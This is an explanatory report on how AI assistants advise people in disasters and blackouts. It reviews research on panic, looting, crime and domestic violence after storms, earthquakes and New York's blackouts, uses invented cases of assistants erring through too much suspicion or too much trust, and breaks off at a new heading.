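# How AI assistants should advise people during disasters and blackouts

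## Disaster research, AI assistants and two opposite mistakes

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a language-model program that answers questions in conversation. People use these programs for everyday tasks like recipes and tax forms, and when a storm approaches or the power fails, they can ask the same program whether to leave, whether the tap water is safe, or whether to open the door to a stranger. Some of these questions are about physics and chemistry, but many also depend on what other people will do. Advice to lock up and keep quiet makes sense on a street full of burglars, but is poor advice where neighbours are checking on the elderly. An assistant usually has no direct information about what is happening on the user's street.

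Disaster research is a branch of social science that studies how people and organisations behave before, during and after disasters. Its best-known finding, which most people don't expect, is that people usually respond by helping others and that officials often overestimate disorder. Burglary, fraud and domestic violence also occur.

### Where disaster research came from

*Images of Disaster Behavior* (Quarantelli and Dynes, 1971) traces disaster research back to Samuel Prince's study of the 1917 explosion of a munitions ship in the harbour of Halifax, Nova Scotia. Studies remained isolated until after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb led to steady funding. According to *Metaphors Matter* (Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski, 2006), American federal agencies wanted to know whether civilians would panic and society would break down after a nuclear attack, and they hoped that behaviour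 in peacetime disasters would give a clue. Expectations of the public were low, and Ghamari-Tabrizi quotes the physician Frank Fremont-Smith, who called the United States "relatively ripe for a panic reaction".

The first research group opened in 1949 at the University of Chicago's National Opinion Research Center, on the initiative of a branch of the army. Before it closed in 1954, its staff interviewed more than 1,000 people who had been through 70 disasters, according to Stehrenberger (2014). Meanwhile, researchers at the University of Maryland were working on "methods for the prevention of panic" (Quarantelli 1987, quoted in Drabek). The National Research Council's Committee on Disaster Studies was formed in 1952, after the Surgeons General of the Army, Navy and Air Force requested research on disasters "caused by enemy action". The committee started one of its projects after its technical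 director read in a newspaper about "panic" in flooded Port Jervis, where a rumour of a dam-break had spread. *The Effects of a Threatening Rumor on a Disaster-Stricken Community* (Danzig, Thayer and Galanter 1958) reports the results.

The longest-lived group, the Disaster Research Center, opened at Ohio State University in 1963 and later moved to the University of Delaware. Its teams usually went to the scene quickly, interviewed residents and officials, and compared what they said with records. Researchers in the field asked flood evacuees in Denver whom they had left home with, counted hospital beds after an explosion in Indianapolis, and went through police figures in New Orleans. Tierney and her co-authors write that by the 1960s researchers had found, contrary to their sponsors' expectations, that panic was not a problem in disasters and that residents did much of the searching and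 rescuing themselves.

Military sponsorship still influenced the evidence. Stehrenberger argues in *The Politics of Producing Social Science Disaster Knowledge* that researchers in the 1950s chose sudden, local disasters because those most resembled a bombing, and that this preference continued after the military funding ended. They neglected slow disasters such as epidemics. Women and Black scholars were scarce in the field for decades, which she thinks helps explain why researchers wrote so little about gender and racism. Most of the fieldwork was also American, and *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* advises caution in applying the findings to other countries. Quarantelli and Dynes were less worried about this because, in their own work abroad, they were struck more by the similarities than the differences. The focus on short disasters seems the more serious limit here, because what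 people do in the two days after a tornado is only indirect evidence of what they would do in the third week of a blackout.

### Panic, looting and other terms

In everyday speech "panic" covers almost any strong fear. Disaster researchers use it for fear that leads to flight or other action harmful to oneself or others. Quarantelli and Dynes emphasize that a person in panic flees without any thought for anyone else, whereas most people who flee take others with them.

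Suppose a woman smells smoke on the stairs of her apartment building at night. Her hands shake. She calls the man downstairs to ask whether he smells it too, and checks the residents' group chat. Then she wakes her children, bangs on the door across the landing and hurries everyone down to the street. She didn't panic, though a bystander might well say she did. She was afraid of a real fire, looked for information, and got her family and a neighbour out. It would have been panic if she had run out and left her children asleep.

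Research on real events supports each part of that distinction. When a flood threatened the Denver area in 1965, 92% of family members left together, according to a study by Drabek that Quarantelli and Dynes cite. Tierney and colleagues regard the rush for information during the 2001 anthrax attacks as an extension of everyday conversation, not the panic that commentators took it for. They also object to calling it panic when people outside a danger zone leave because they dislike risk or do not trust the warning. Survivors use the word "panic" loosely too. Clarke (2002), in *Panic*, describes a passenger on an airliner that crashed and burned at Little Rock in 1999. The man said that "panic set in", and then told investigators that he and several others had pulled at a hole in the fuselage to widen it, and that he had let a flight attendant and six to eight other people out ahead of him.

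Panic is still possible. Clarke accepts that some stampedes and some uncontrolled flight are real, and he concedes that there is no proper statistic for how rare panic is, because nobody has surveyed all disasters. Quarantelli and Dynes thought panic required an unusual combination of conditions: a sudden and direct threat to life, a confined space, exits that seem to be closing, and other people nearby who have already abandoned you.

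Prosocial behaviour is action meant to help others, such as rescuing people, sharing supplies or checking on neighbours. The definition depends on intention, so volunteers who crowd into a hospital that already has enough staff are behaving prosocially even if they get in the way.

Looting means theft from homes or shops during a disaster. Quarantelli and Dynes point out that the word has military roots and suggests an invading army taking what the owner cannot defend. Crime studies usually measure looting through recorded burglary, which leaves out unreported thefts. News reports can be a worse guide, because the label depends on who applies it. Tierney and colleagues note that after Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, a widely circulated set of photographs had captions in which Black residents were "looting" goods and white residents doing the same thing were "finding" them.

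Stockpiling is buying more than usual in expectation of a shortage or emergency. When many people do it at once, it is usually called panic buying. The term is misleading because a shopper who picks up extra water before a hurricane is not panicking in the researchers' sense, even if many such purchases together may empty the shelves.

Last, a disaster myth is a widespread belief about behaviour in disasters that the researchers' evidence contradicts. Quarantelli and Dynes listed six popular images of this kind:

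1. People facing great danger panic.
2. Those who do not panic are too stunned to look after themselves.
3. Local organisations cannot cope, partly because their own staff are overwhelmed.
4. Looting and other crime spread.
5. Morale collapses, and people prepare to leave for good.
6. Only firm leadership, probably from outside, can prevent total chaos.

Quarantelli and Dynes cared about these images because officials act on them. An official who expects a warning to cause panic has a reason to hold it back until the last minute, which is close to what Clarke and Chess later called elite panic. Calling the images myths means only that they are wrong about what is typical. Quarantelli and Dynes explicitly did not deny that people sometimes exploit disaster victims.

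### How an assistant arrives at an answer

An assistant's advice can draw on what the model learned in training, what it can look up, and what its operator has told it to do.

Developers pre-train a language model on an enormous body of text, adjusting it until it predicts well how text continues. Post-training then shapes how the model applies that ability and how it behaves towards a user. The Japanese science journalist 小岩井 (2026) reports this account from a government panel on AI and consumer problems. Panel material also described the step from question to answer as a black box, because people cannot interpret the numbers in between. This is a problem for disaster advice because a model may have absorbed two conflicting pictures of how people behave. Its training text very probably includes disaster sociology, but it must also include a great deal of news, and Tierney and colleagues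 say that a "looting frame" appears in disaster reporting almost invariably. Testing is needed to find out which picture shapes a given answer.

An assistant's training data also ends on a particular date, so it contains nothing about tonight's storm. The assistant needs a web search or a connected live feed to find an official alert (a warning, watch or advisory from a responsible public body), a road closure or an outage map. Huang, DeVincenzo and Chandler reviewed how chatbots perform on disaster tasks, and Columbia Climate School's *Can Generative AI Help Strengthen Disaster Preparedness and Resilience Among Youth?* summarises the weaknesses they found. Many of the chatbots relied on data that could be old or not local. Most depended on the user knowing what to ask, and they sometimes made errors, especially when events moved fast. They also needed electricity and an internet connection,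 which are the first things people lose in a blackout.

The operator is the company or agency that offers the assistant to the public. The American Red Cross, for example, has a chatbot named Clara for disaster guidance. Operators commonly write standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question and that the user does not normally see. These instructions can supply local facts, such as shelter addresses, and can also bar the assistant from discussing certain subjects.

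Suppose a man writes to an AI assistant, "The power has been off since noon and there are people shouting outside. Should I drive to my sister's?" From its training, the assistant has general advice about outages and a default assumption about who shouts in the street during one. If it searches, it might also find that a wind warning runs until midnight and that the bridge on his route is closed. If he is using his electricity company's assistant, and the company has limited it to billing and repairs, it may estimate when the power will return but not mention the shouting. The answer will read as a single piece of advice, so he can't easily tell which parts rest on tonight's facts and which on default assumptions.

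### How many people ask

Good figures on the use of AI assistants during disasters are scarce, and surveys of news habits are the nearest substitute. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*. About half used chatbots, roughly a quarter did so daily, and 13% used them for news. Chatbot use differed a lot by age, and about three-quarters of those 65 and older never used one.

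For breaking news, which is closer to an emergency, only 1% of American adults went first to a chatbot in December 2025, while 36% went to a news organisation they preferred and 28% to a search engine (St. Aubin, *Where do Americans turn first for information about breaking news?*, 2026). More people than that probably see AI-written advice, since six in ten of the adults Gottfried and colleagues surveyed said they read the AI summaries above search results. Google withholds these summaries for some news searches, particularly on breaking stories, but shows them for background questions related to the news, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Someone who searches for the latest on a hurricane may therefore see news reports, but may see an AI summary when searching for how long insulin keeps without a refrigerator.

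The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, based on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, found that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year and was 17% in the youngest age group. Press Gazette notes that use did not rise in Britain or the United States. In 27 markets where 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, only 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through to the original source. More than half of the chatbot users therefore do not regularly open the page that would show them when an alert was issued and for which district.

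Use of generative AI overall is growing faster than its use for news. In Japan, where earthquakes and typhoons are routine, the share of people who have ever used it rose from 26.7% in fiscal 2024 to 58.8% in fiscal 2025, according to a communications ministry white paper, 総務省's *令和8年版 情報通信白書* (2026). The second survey added teenagers, but among people aged 20 and over, the group in the earlier survey, the share still nearly doubled, to 52.2%. Some people now use it during disasters. Jiji Press' *Generative AI Aiding Quake Relief in Kumamoto* (2026) reports that a woman in an evacuation centre used generative AI on her phone to build an online information board after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake in Kumamoto Prefecture in July 2026. Fake videos, apparently also made with AI, were circulating at the same time.

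Officials also ask AI assistants for help. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) is based on workshops and interviews with 49 people, including American emergency managers. Some of the managers used language models for research, translation and drafting incident plans, and some of them or their staff did so through personal accounts that their employer had not approved. The managers doubted the models' accuracy. More than half of local emergency management agencies in the United States have at most one full-time employee, so an assistant's draft may get no second reader there.

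### Two opposite mistakes

An AI assistant can misjudge other people in a disaster in two opposite ways. It can assume that much of the public will turn to theft and violence once the power goes out, or it can trust everyone, assuming that disasters bring out the best in people. The cases that follow are invented.

Suppose that on the second night of a blackout, a neighbour with a generator knocks on a woman's door. Her father depends on an electric oxygen concentrator, and its battery is running down. She doesn't know who is knocking, so she asks an AI assistant what to do. It tells her that intruders take advantage of outages and that she should stay silent and away from the door. The neighbour concludes that the family has left. In the same county, the emergency manager asks the assistant when to issue a flood warning. It suggests waiting until police are stationed around the shops, to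 prevent panic and looting, and families near the river lose an hour and a half in which they could have driven out.

Assuming that people behave well after disasters also does harm, though the harm is less noticeable. A man with a tree through his roof asks whether to pay a roofer who has just turned up and wants $4,000 in cash today. The assistant tells him that communities pull together after storms and that he should accept help when it comes. He pays, and the roofer does not return. A shelter manager who is short of staff asks whether she can skip background checks on volunteers and do without a private place to report assaults. The assistant cites research that crime falls after disasters and says she can. When a woman's violent former partner follows her into the shelter, she has no private place to report him.

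An assistant would not avoid these harms by being moderately suspicious of everyone, because two people on the same street could need different advice on the same night. The woman with the oxygen concentrator needed to speak to the man at her door, while the man with the broken roof needed to check who the roofer was before paying.

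## What people do after disasters and blackouts

A neighbour with a generator and a dishonest roofer may both turn up after the same storm. An assistant that knows only that someone is at the door has to start from the base rate, which is how often each kind of visitor turns up in comparable cases. Sociologists and criminologists have disagreed for decades about how often crime follows disasters. Much of the dispute comes from counting different crimes, in different places, over different lengths of time.

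### The case that looting is rare

The sociologist E. L. Quarantelli, founding director of the Disaster Research Center, set out the classic view in an encyclopedia entry, *Looting and Antisocial Behavior in Disasters* (1994). He wrote that looting is not a problem during the emergency in a typical disaster, and that often there is not a single case. Any thieves usually come from outside the community and take things of little value, often as souvenirs. Occasionally they belong to the security forces sent to guard the area. Yet surveys typically find that 70% to 90% of people in a stricken area have heard stories of looting. Because these stories circulate whether or not anyone has stolen anything, a user who has heard one has very little evidence that looting is happening nearby.

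According to Quarantelli, overall crime also falls, as measured by both reports to the police and arrests. Police ignore offences such as illegal parking during an emergency, which lowers the figures, but he doubted that this could explain a drop across all types of crime, and surveys of residents found no surge in unreported crime. Fraud occurs later, during the early recovery, when some people file false damage claims, obtain relief supplies illegally or fail to carry out repairs they have contracted to do, sometimes on a large scale.

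Quarantelli limited these claims to urban, industrialised Western societies. Where stealing is common every day, he expected it to continue at its usual rate, and observers might wrongly blame the disaster. He also named St. Croix in the US Virgin Islands as an exception. After Hurricane Hugo in 1989, people there looted openly and in large numbers, as people had in the American riots of the late 1960s. He argued that ordinary disaster looters act alone and in secret, and that their community condemns them. His entry contains no crime counts, so "rare" could mean one house in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand, a difference that might matter to a family deciding whether to leave home.

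### Why people help, and for how long

In 1961 the sociologist Charles Fritz described the "therapeutic community" that forms after a disaster, when people concentrate on helping one another and restoring normal life. *Forecasting Crime During Disaster* (Van Brown, 2026) collects explanations for this from Fritz and others. Fritz thought that a shared shock leads people to drop their quarrels, that visible suffering arouses sympathy, and that survivors see a chance to change things. Quarantelli and Dynes added that the threat comes from outside the community, so residents can unite against it, and that it is easy to identify, so they can organise quickly. Almost all residents agree that the trapped and injured come first. Everyday worries recede, and social rank matters less for a while.

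If these explanations are right, solidarity should be weaker where they don't apply. Residents may not unite if they blame an electricity company or a government for the emergency, or if help reaches one district and not the next. Van Brown doubts that disasters make people more equal at all in very unequal cities. Many New Orleans residents could not leave before Hurricane Katrina because they had no car, and some of the poorest ended up in the Superdome stadium, where conditions became appalling.

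Solidarity also fades. *Social movements and collective behavior*, a review of social psychology studies, reports that the first "heroic" phase lasts two to three weeks, does not occur everywhere, and does not remove existing conflicts. How people behave in the first weekend is therefore a poor guide to how they will behave in the second month.

### Disasters and catastrophes

Quarantelli explained some of the exceptions by scale. His essay *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, written for the Social Science Research Council after Katrina, uses "catastrophe" for an event that damages most of a community's buildings, including the bases of its emergency services. Local officials cannot do their normal work, and nearby towns cannot send help because they need it themselves. Work, schooling, electricity and telephones stop at the same time. National reporters replace local ones and pass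 on more rumours, and national politicians become directly involved.

His examples show how large the gap can be. Hurricane Hugo destroyed or badly damaged more than 90% of the homes on St. Croix, so people who lost a house could not move in with relatives nearby. The 1985 Mexico City earthquake was a major disaster, but it destroyed less than 2% of the city's housing, and people who had to leave home stayed with friends and family.

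Quarantelli thought that individuals behave much the same in a catastrophe as in a smaller disaster. They seldom panic, families leave together and neighbours help each other, but organisations do much worse. He accepted that there was looting during Hurricane Katrina but said that prosocial behaviour was "by far the norm", and that mass looting requires other conditions as well as a catastrophe.

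Anyone can check Quarantelli's criteria for a catastrophe, such as damaged homes and police stations, without knowing whether people looted. This partly answers the objection that a sociologist could protect the theory by reclassifying a disaster as a catastrophe whenever looting breaks out. The New York blackout of 1977 is harder to reconcile with the theory, because people looted even though the power failure left the city's buildings standing.

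### Interviews after Katrina

Katrina flooded about 80% of New Orleans, and news reports of looting spread widely. The Disaster Research Center sent a team to the Gulf Coast in late September 2005, about three weeks after the storm. *Disaster Realities in the Aftermath of Hurricane Katrina* (Barsky, Trainor and Torres, 2006) describes 64 interviews from Louisiana. The researchers spoke to evacuees in a Baton Rouge shelter and in a hotel, other residents, volunteers, and people working for the Red Cross and for local, state and federal agencies. They chose people likely to be well informed and asked them to suggest others. This method gathers accounts quickly, but it cannot show what share of the population helped or stole.

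The team distinguished looting from "appropriating", which means taking someone else's property to use in the emergency, perhaps intending to return it. Their informants disagreed about how common each had been. A railway police officer at the train station, which had become a temporary jail, thought 75% of the cases involved things people needed to stay alive. An evacuee thought 80% of looters took luxuries. The officer said most of the looting happened in the first week, while a New Orleans law enforcement official said there had been little that week and much more when the city reopened.

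Accounts of helping were more consistent. Many interviewees believed that most people had behaved well and gone out of their way to help others. One official described residents who took trucks from the water plant and drove around giving out drinking water. Many who had taken goods, or knew someone who had, said the goods were shared. Police might record such acts as theft, though the purpose was to keep other people alive.

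Barsky and colleagues also suggest that theft fell, but their figures do not establish this. The temporary jail had recorded 237 arrests by 28 September, or about eight a day since landfall. In 2004 the city recorded 17,782 thefts and burglaries, or 48.7 a day. These rates can't be compared directly, because most thefts and burglaries never lead to an arrest. Most residents had also left the city by 28 September. The team warned that the storm could have disrupted record-keeping and that officers might have differed in whom they chose to arrest. The interviews are better evidence that helping was common than that looting was rare.

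### The criminologists' reply

Criminologists Kelly Frailing and Dee Wood Harper (2010) tried to measure looting through recorded burglary. In *School Kids and Oil Rigs*, they compared burglary rates in the months before and after Katrina with those around the hurricanes that hit New Orleans in 1947 and 1965. The rates around Katrina were significantly higher. They attribute this to the city's long decline, in which it lost residents and well-paid manufacturing jobs and gained low-paid work in hotels and restaurants. But burglary was already higher in the month before Katrina than before the earlier storms, so the storms cannot explain all of the difference.

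*Examining Postdisaster Behavior Through a Criminological Lens*, a later work by Frailing and Harper, reports short-term increases in burglary after several recent, high-profile disasters. Their *Property Crime in Disaster* (2017) concludes that burglary increases in certain circumstances, including where an area was already poor and where both police and watchful neighbours are absent afterwards. Their *More Evidence and Future Considerations for a Criminology of Disaster* reports that burglary rose in Houston in the week Hurricane Harvey struck in 2017, compared with the same week in the two previous years. They also note that murder, robbery, aggravated assault and burglary in San Juan, Puerto Rico, were higher in the month of Hurricane Maria than a year later. That comparison is weaker, since crime could have fallen by the following year for many other reasons.

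Criminologists explain such increases in two main ways. According to routine activity theory, a crime requires a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of anyone able to protect it, all at the same time and place. An evacuation can remove the people who would protect a street overnight. According to strain theory, people who cannot reach accepted goals by accepted means, or who suffer discrimination and loss, may become angry, and some turn to crime. A disaster adds to the losses people have already suffered.

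If looting depends mainly on opportunity, thieves should target empty houses in rich and poor districts alike and stop when the owners return, whereas if strain matters more, looting should be concentrated in places with long-standing grievances. Van Brown cites research in which looters were more likely to hit businesses in poorer areas than in prosperous ones. That fits strain theory, though the same pattern would appear if looters stayed close to home. In an earlier paper, *Conflict or consensus?* (2019), van Brown argues that looters in riots and in some disasters share a motive, the belief that they have no other way to voice their grievances. This challenges Quarantelli's distinction between looting in riots and looting in disasters.

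Giving away supplies may also reduce looting. Frailing and Harper mention that after a tropical storm in Darwin, Australia, supermarkets gave away necessities for nearly a month, with very few reports of hoarding, and the government later repaid the owners. One city's experience isn't proof, but people who can get food for free have less reason to break into a shop for it.

### How much of the dispute is about measurement

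Quarantelli was describing the emergency period of a typical disaster, while Frailing and Harper studied police figures for weeks or months around unusually severe ones, so their findings can both be right. A town may have no looting on the night of a tornado and a cluster of burglaries two weeks later, when half the houses are still empty.

Crime figures after a disaster can overstate or understate crime. If half of a city's residents leave and the number of burglaries stays the same, the burglary rate per resident doubles. Damage also makes thefts hard to identify, since someone who returns to a wrecked house and finds the television gone may not know whether a burglar or the flood took it. Van Brown reports that New Orleans police filed nearly half of the city's looting complaints after Katrina under a special code for lost or stolen property because they could not easily separate theft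 from storm losses.

There is also less research on looting than the long debate about it might suggest. The systematic review *Looting and antisocial behavior after disasters* (Sheikhi, Javanbakhtian and Heidari, 2025) searched six databases and narrowed 2,467 records to eight articles. It grouped their findings under socioeconomic status, social capital (the ties and trust between residents), the media, and prevention. These themes help explain where looting might occur, but they do not provide a rate that an assistant could quote.

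Quarantelli thought that a disaster normally suppresses crime, whereas Van Brown thinks that it brings out whatever was there before. Even perfect records would not settle this disagreement. That would require comparing many places, including ones where nothing happened.

### 93,274 storms, floods and other hazards

The largest study so far, *Effects of Natural Hazards on Spatio-Temporal Patterns of (Violent) Crime* by Delos Santos, Boyle and colleagues, combines two American databases. Its crime data come from the National Incident-Based Reporting System, to which police agencies report individual incidents, and its hazard data come from SHELDUS, which records events and losses. The study excludes events that caused less than $1,000 of property damage or came too close to another event. It compares crime in each affected jurisdiction before and after the event, leaving out crimes committed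 during it.

They repeated the comparison on four time scales, using up to 14 periods on each side of an event. The weekly scale had 93,274 events, the two-week scale 50,586, the monthly scale 20,646 and the quarterly scale 2,113. The number falls on longer scales because an event had to be at least five periods away from any other damaging hazard. On the quarterly scale that is more than a year, which excludes the places that disasters hit most often.

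The method is based on regression discontinuity design. One line is fitted to crime rates before an event and another to those after it. A gap between the lines at the time of the event is a "step", and a difference in their steepness is a change in "slope". The researchers also grouped the data by crime rate and fitted separate models to each group.

Total crime rose abruptly but slightly on the weekly and two-week scales, and only in the group with the lowest crime rates. These rises did not persist. On the monthly scale, the significant abrupt change was a drop, and the monthly and quarterly trends also turned downward.

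The weekly step was 0.0304 and the monthly one −0.0278. These are changes in a transformed crime rate, though readers could easily mistake them for a 3% rise and a 3% fall. The researchers first applied a Box-Cox transformation, which replaces a crime rate y with (y^λ − 1)/λ, with λ chosen to make lopsided data more even. A coefficient of 0.03 would mean a change of about 3% only if λ were zero, where the formula becomes the logarithm of y. For other values of λ, the same coefficient means a different percentage change in a quiet town than in a violent one.

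Crime mostly fell after winter weather and mostly rose after severe thunderstorms. Flooding was associated with less crime in the monthly data. Delos Santos and colleagues suggest that snow keeps everyone, including offenders, at home over a wide area, while a thunderstorm damages a few streets and draws police away from the rest. Part of the contrast could also be seasonal, because snow falls in winter and thunderstorms are most common in the warmer months, when crime tends to be higher.

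Some of the study's details may be unreliable. Its discussion does not always match its tables. It describes all the significant coefficients for violent crime as positive, but three of the five are negative. It does the same for the models based on property losses, where four of the nine are negative. Grouping the data by crime rate is also risky, because crime is what the models are meant to explain. If a storm sharply raises a town's crime rate, the town's later weeks may fall in a different group from its earlier ones, and neither group's model will detect the jump. The study also tests a large number of models, so some of its nearly 200 significant coefficients will be due to chance.

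The events were mostly ordinary bad weather. Michigan contributed 15,940 of them, Louisiana 407, Mississippi 29 and Florida none. In separate models for Michigan and South Carolina, which used plain crime rates and no groups, every significant change in crime was a decrease. The results are decent evidence that crime does not stay high after a typical damaging storm. They provide little evidence about catastrophes or about the hours when people are most likely to loot, which the method excludes.

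### Florida, US counties and Mexico

Studies of larger areas also disagree, though less than it appears from their headlines. According to Delos Santos and colleagues, Zahran and colleagues (2009) found that reported property and violent crime in Florida fell after disasters, while domestic violence rose. Berrebi, Karlinsky and Yonah (2021), in *Individual and community behavioral responses to natural disasters*, used about ten years of data from US counties and found that disasters reduced crime in the communities they struck. Crime often rose in neighbouring areas that escaped damage, according to ISRAEL21c's *Charity, not crime, rises when natural disaster strikes*. Donations followed the same pattern, falling in the stricken county and rising in its neighbours.

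These results support Quarantelli's view of the stricken area itself. They don't show whether some offenders moved to the neighbouring county or whether police left it to help. Delos Santos and colleagues object that such studies use coarse time scales, which could hide one bad week in a year's total.

Ghosh (2026), in *Do Storms Bring Crime?*, followed US counties from 1980 to 2020 and found that minor hurricanes had little effect on crime. After major hurricanes, property crime was 8.5% above its baseline over the following decade, and the effect was larger in counties with lower incomes or less experience of disasters. Ghosh attributes the early increase to evacuation orders and to who moved away, and the later increase to falling incomes. This is evidence against a simple claim that disasters reduce crime, but property crime in the years after a hurricane, in counties that have grown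 poorer, is a different problem from looting during a blackout.

After two strong earthquakes struck Mexico in September 2017, researchers compared the change in crime in affected places with the change elsewhere over the same period. They subtracted the second from the first (a method called difference-in-differences) so that a nationwide rise in crime would not count as an effect of the earthquakes. *Do earthquakes increase or decrease crime?* (Silverio-Murillo, Balmori de la Miyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that assault rose by 14% and vandalism by 8%. It also covers residential burglary, the crime closest to looting, but does not list it among the crimes that rose. Another study of the same earthquakes, *Organized crime after earthquakes*, found a 4% rise in kidnapping.

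The evidence that crime falls comes mainly from the United States and from averages over many events of all sizes, while the evidence that it rises comes from major hurricanes, unusually troubled cities, and Mexico. An assistant that applies an American average to a user in Oaxaca makes the mistake Quarantelli warned against when he limited his claims to Western industrial societies.

### Three blackouts in New York

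Blackouts allow a cleaner comparison because they leave buildings undamaged and can happen in the same city more than once, as they did in New York in 1965, 1977 and 2003. Van Brown finds no widespread violent or property crime after the 1965 and 2003 blackouts, when something closer to a therapeutic community emerged.

In July 1977, lightning strikes shut down New York City's power system, and full service did not return until the following day. Looting and fires broke out. Police made more than 3,700 arrests, and the blackout cost the city $300 million. The city had nearly seven million residents, so there was roughly one arrest for every 1,900 people. Many looters must have escaped, but even if there were ten looters for each arrest, more than 99% of New Yorkers took no part.

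Van Brown attributes the difference to the state of the city. Between 1969 and 1979, New York lost almost a million residents and half a million jobs, and the poverty rate rose from 14.5% to 20.2%. The city nearly went bankrupt in 1975. An official inquiry had found deep corruption in the police, and a serial killer known as the Son of Sam was at large. The National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, argued that disadvantaged people did not feel bound by rules that had never worked for them.

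This is plausible, but three blackouts are too few to prove it. Van Brown notes that poverty remained high in New York from 1979 to 1999, yet the city stayed calm in 2003. She suggests that the strains combined differently in 1977, but that explanation could fit almost any outcome after the fact. The 1977 blackout was also confined to the city, while the other two spread much further. She chose New York and New Orleans because crime had occurred there, so the comparison cannot show how many equally poor cities stayed peaceful. She says researchers should study those too.

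New York had three blackouts but widespread looting in only one, so darkness alone does not cause looting. The absence of physical damage does not guarantee calm either. An assistant can use the calm blackouts to judge what usually happens, but they do not justify telling a shopkeeper in a city with severe unrest that nobody will break in.

### Violence at home and in shelters

The evidence that harm increases after disasters is more consistent for abuse by partners than for looting by strangers. *Intersections of Intimate Partner Violence and Natural Disasters* (Boddy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 27 studies from 1990 to early 2023. Of the 17 that reported on physical violence by a partner, 14 found a significant increase after a disaster, as did seven of the ten that reported on psychological abuse. Drought was the main exception, since most of the drought studies found no clear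 link with physical violence.

One of the studies found that reported crime fell but domestic violence rose after the 2010 and 2011 earthquakes around Christchurch, New Zealand. Police reports dropped by about 18%, from 20,423 in the two years before to 16,664 in the two years after. Domestic violence was the only crime to increase, going from under 2% of the total to just under 4%.

Surveys can find violence that police records miss. In a survey of 445 adults in Mississippi, physical violence against women by their partners increased by 98% after Katrina. In New Orleans, yearly police calls about domestic violence fell from about 13,100 to 4,852. The population had also fallen, by 54%, so calls per resident fell by roughly a fifth. That drop may reflect who had returned or how hard it was to get help, so it does not show that homes had become safer.

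During a long blackout, a helpline may get few calls only because people can't get through. After a snowstorm in New Zealand in 2006, reports of domestic violence dropped at first because the storm had damaged the phone lines. The following month, the number of cases almost doubled, from an average of 14 to 25, and more than half of the women were reporting for the first time.

The studies that Boddy and colleagues reviewed measured violence in many different ways, and six relied on indirect sources such as police reports or refuge records. The reviewers could not tell whether disasters cause new violence, worsen existing violence, or mainly add to risks such as drinking and poverty. The distinction may matter little to a woman with a violent partner, since in each case it is risky to assume that things will calm down in the weeks after a disaster.

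Shelters and camps protect people from the weather but can expose them to violence from each other. In Haiti, partner violence was more common among women in displacement camps after the 2010 earthquake. Another study, of 208 displaced Haitian women, found high rates of abuse but no significant change: 71% reported abuse in the two years before the earthquake and 75% in the two years after. After Hurricane Mitch struck Central America in 1998, 37% of the people who answered a question about sexual violence in refugee camps in Belize said they had experienced it. That survey had no figure from before the hurricane, so it doesn't show that the hurricane caused the violence.

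Boddy and colleagues list a lack of privacy among the risks in temporary housing. They recommend separate, well-lit toilets and shelters where women do not live close to men from other households. These measures address the danger from strangers and neighbours but do little for a woman whose husband abuses her. She needs a private place to report him and somewhere to sleep away from him.

Sexual violence outside the home is less well studied. *Earthquakes and Crimes Against Women* (Silverio-Murillo, Marquez-Padilla and Balmori-de-la-Miyar, 2024) found that after the 2017 earthquakes in Mexico, sexual abuse rose by 11% and rape by 12%, while femicides fell by 2%. *Shaking urban crime*, which examined 1,807 neighbourhoods of Mexico City after the same earthquakes, found new hotspots of sexual abuse, robbery on public transport and domestic violence, but no significant effect on rape. The two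 studies cover different areas and use different methods, so neither disproves the other.

The evidence on violence against children is weaker still. *Violence against children and natural disasters* (Cerna-Turoff, Fischer and colleagues, 2019) found only 11 suitable studies, seven of them American, and no consistent association between disasters and violence in either direction. The results varied far more than chance would explain, with a Cochran's Q (a standard measure of that variation) of 253 instead of the roughly 66 expected from chance alone. Only four studies specified a period after the disaster when they measured violence, so some of the abuse recorded in the others may have happened before it. Some studies also relied on official records or parents' reports, which tend to miss abuse.

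Cerna-Turoff and colleagues could not confirm that abuse of children rises after disasters, but they point out that disasters worsen several known risks, including poverty and stress among carers. An assistant should therefore not claim that abuse rises or that children are as safe as before. They also note that violence against women and against children often occurs in the same household. By that reasoning, a report of violence between parents is a reason to ask about the children too.

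### Conditions that change the risk

No single rate covers all of these harms. The table lists the conditions that researchers have linked to each one. Most of these links are associations, and several of the protective measures are recommendations that nobody has tested in a disaster.

| Harm | Conditions that raise the risk | Conditions that may lower it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
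| Looting of shops | Severe poverty and inequality beforehand; corrupt or overwhelmed police; a catastrophe that cuts off necessities | Early supply of food and water; police whom residents trust; strong local ties | Case studies, mostly of places where looting occurred (Van Brown; Sheikhi and colleagues) |
| Burglary of homes | Long evacuations; absent neighbours and patrols; an area that was already poor | Residents who return early or watch each other's homes; snow that keeps people indoors | Police records, with mixed results (Frailing and Harper; Berrebi and colleagues; Delos Santos and colleagues) |
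| Fraud | The start of recovery, when people need repairs and relief money arrives | Checks on contractors and claims | Well described, but without reliable rates (Quarantelli) |
| Assault and sexual violence in public | A strong earthquake in a place with active street gangs and weakened public services | Little tested | Two national studies and one city study, all from Mexico (Silverio-Murillo and colleagues) |
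| Violence by a partner | Earlier abuse; heavy drinking; lost income; damage to the home; displacement | Stable housing; emergency income; working helplines and refuges | An increase in 14 of 17 studies of physical violence, with the cause unclear (Boddy and colleagues) |
| Violence in shelters and camps | Crowding; lack of privacy; shared or dark toilets; an abuser in the same shelter | Separate, well-lit facilities; private reporting; specialist staff | Small surveys, some without a figure from before the disaster (Boddy and colleagues) |
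| Violence against children | Stressed carers; separation from carers; violence between parents | Support from family and community | No consistent change in 11 studies of uneven quality (Cerna-Turoff and colleagues) |

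## Live alerts, rumours and lost connections

Research on past disasters can help an assistant judge how likely a burglary is, but the assistant has to look up whether a flood warning covers the user's street tonight. It has to do this within seconds and, in a blackout, before the batteries at the local phone masts run out.

### How an assistant checks for danger

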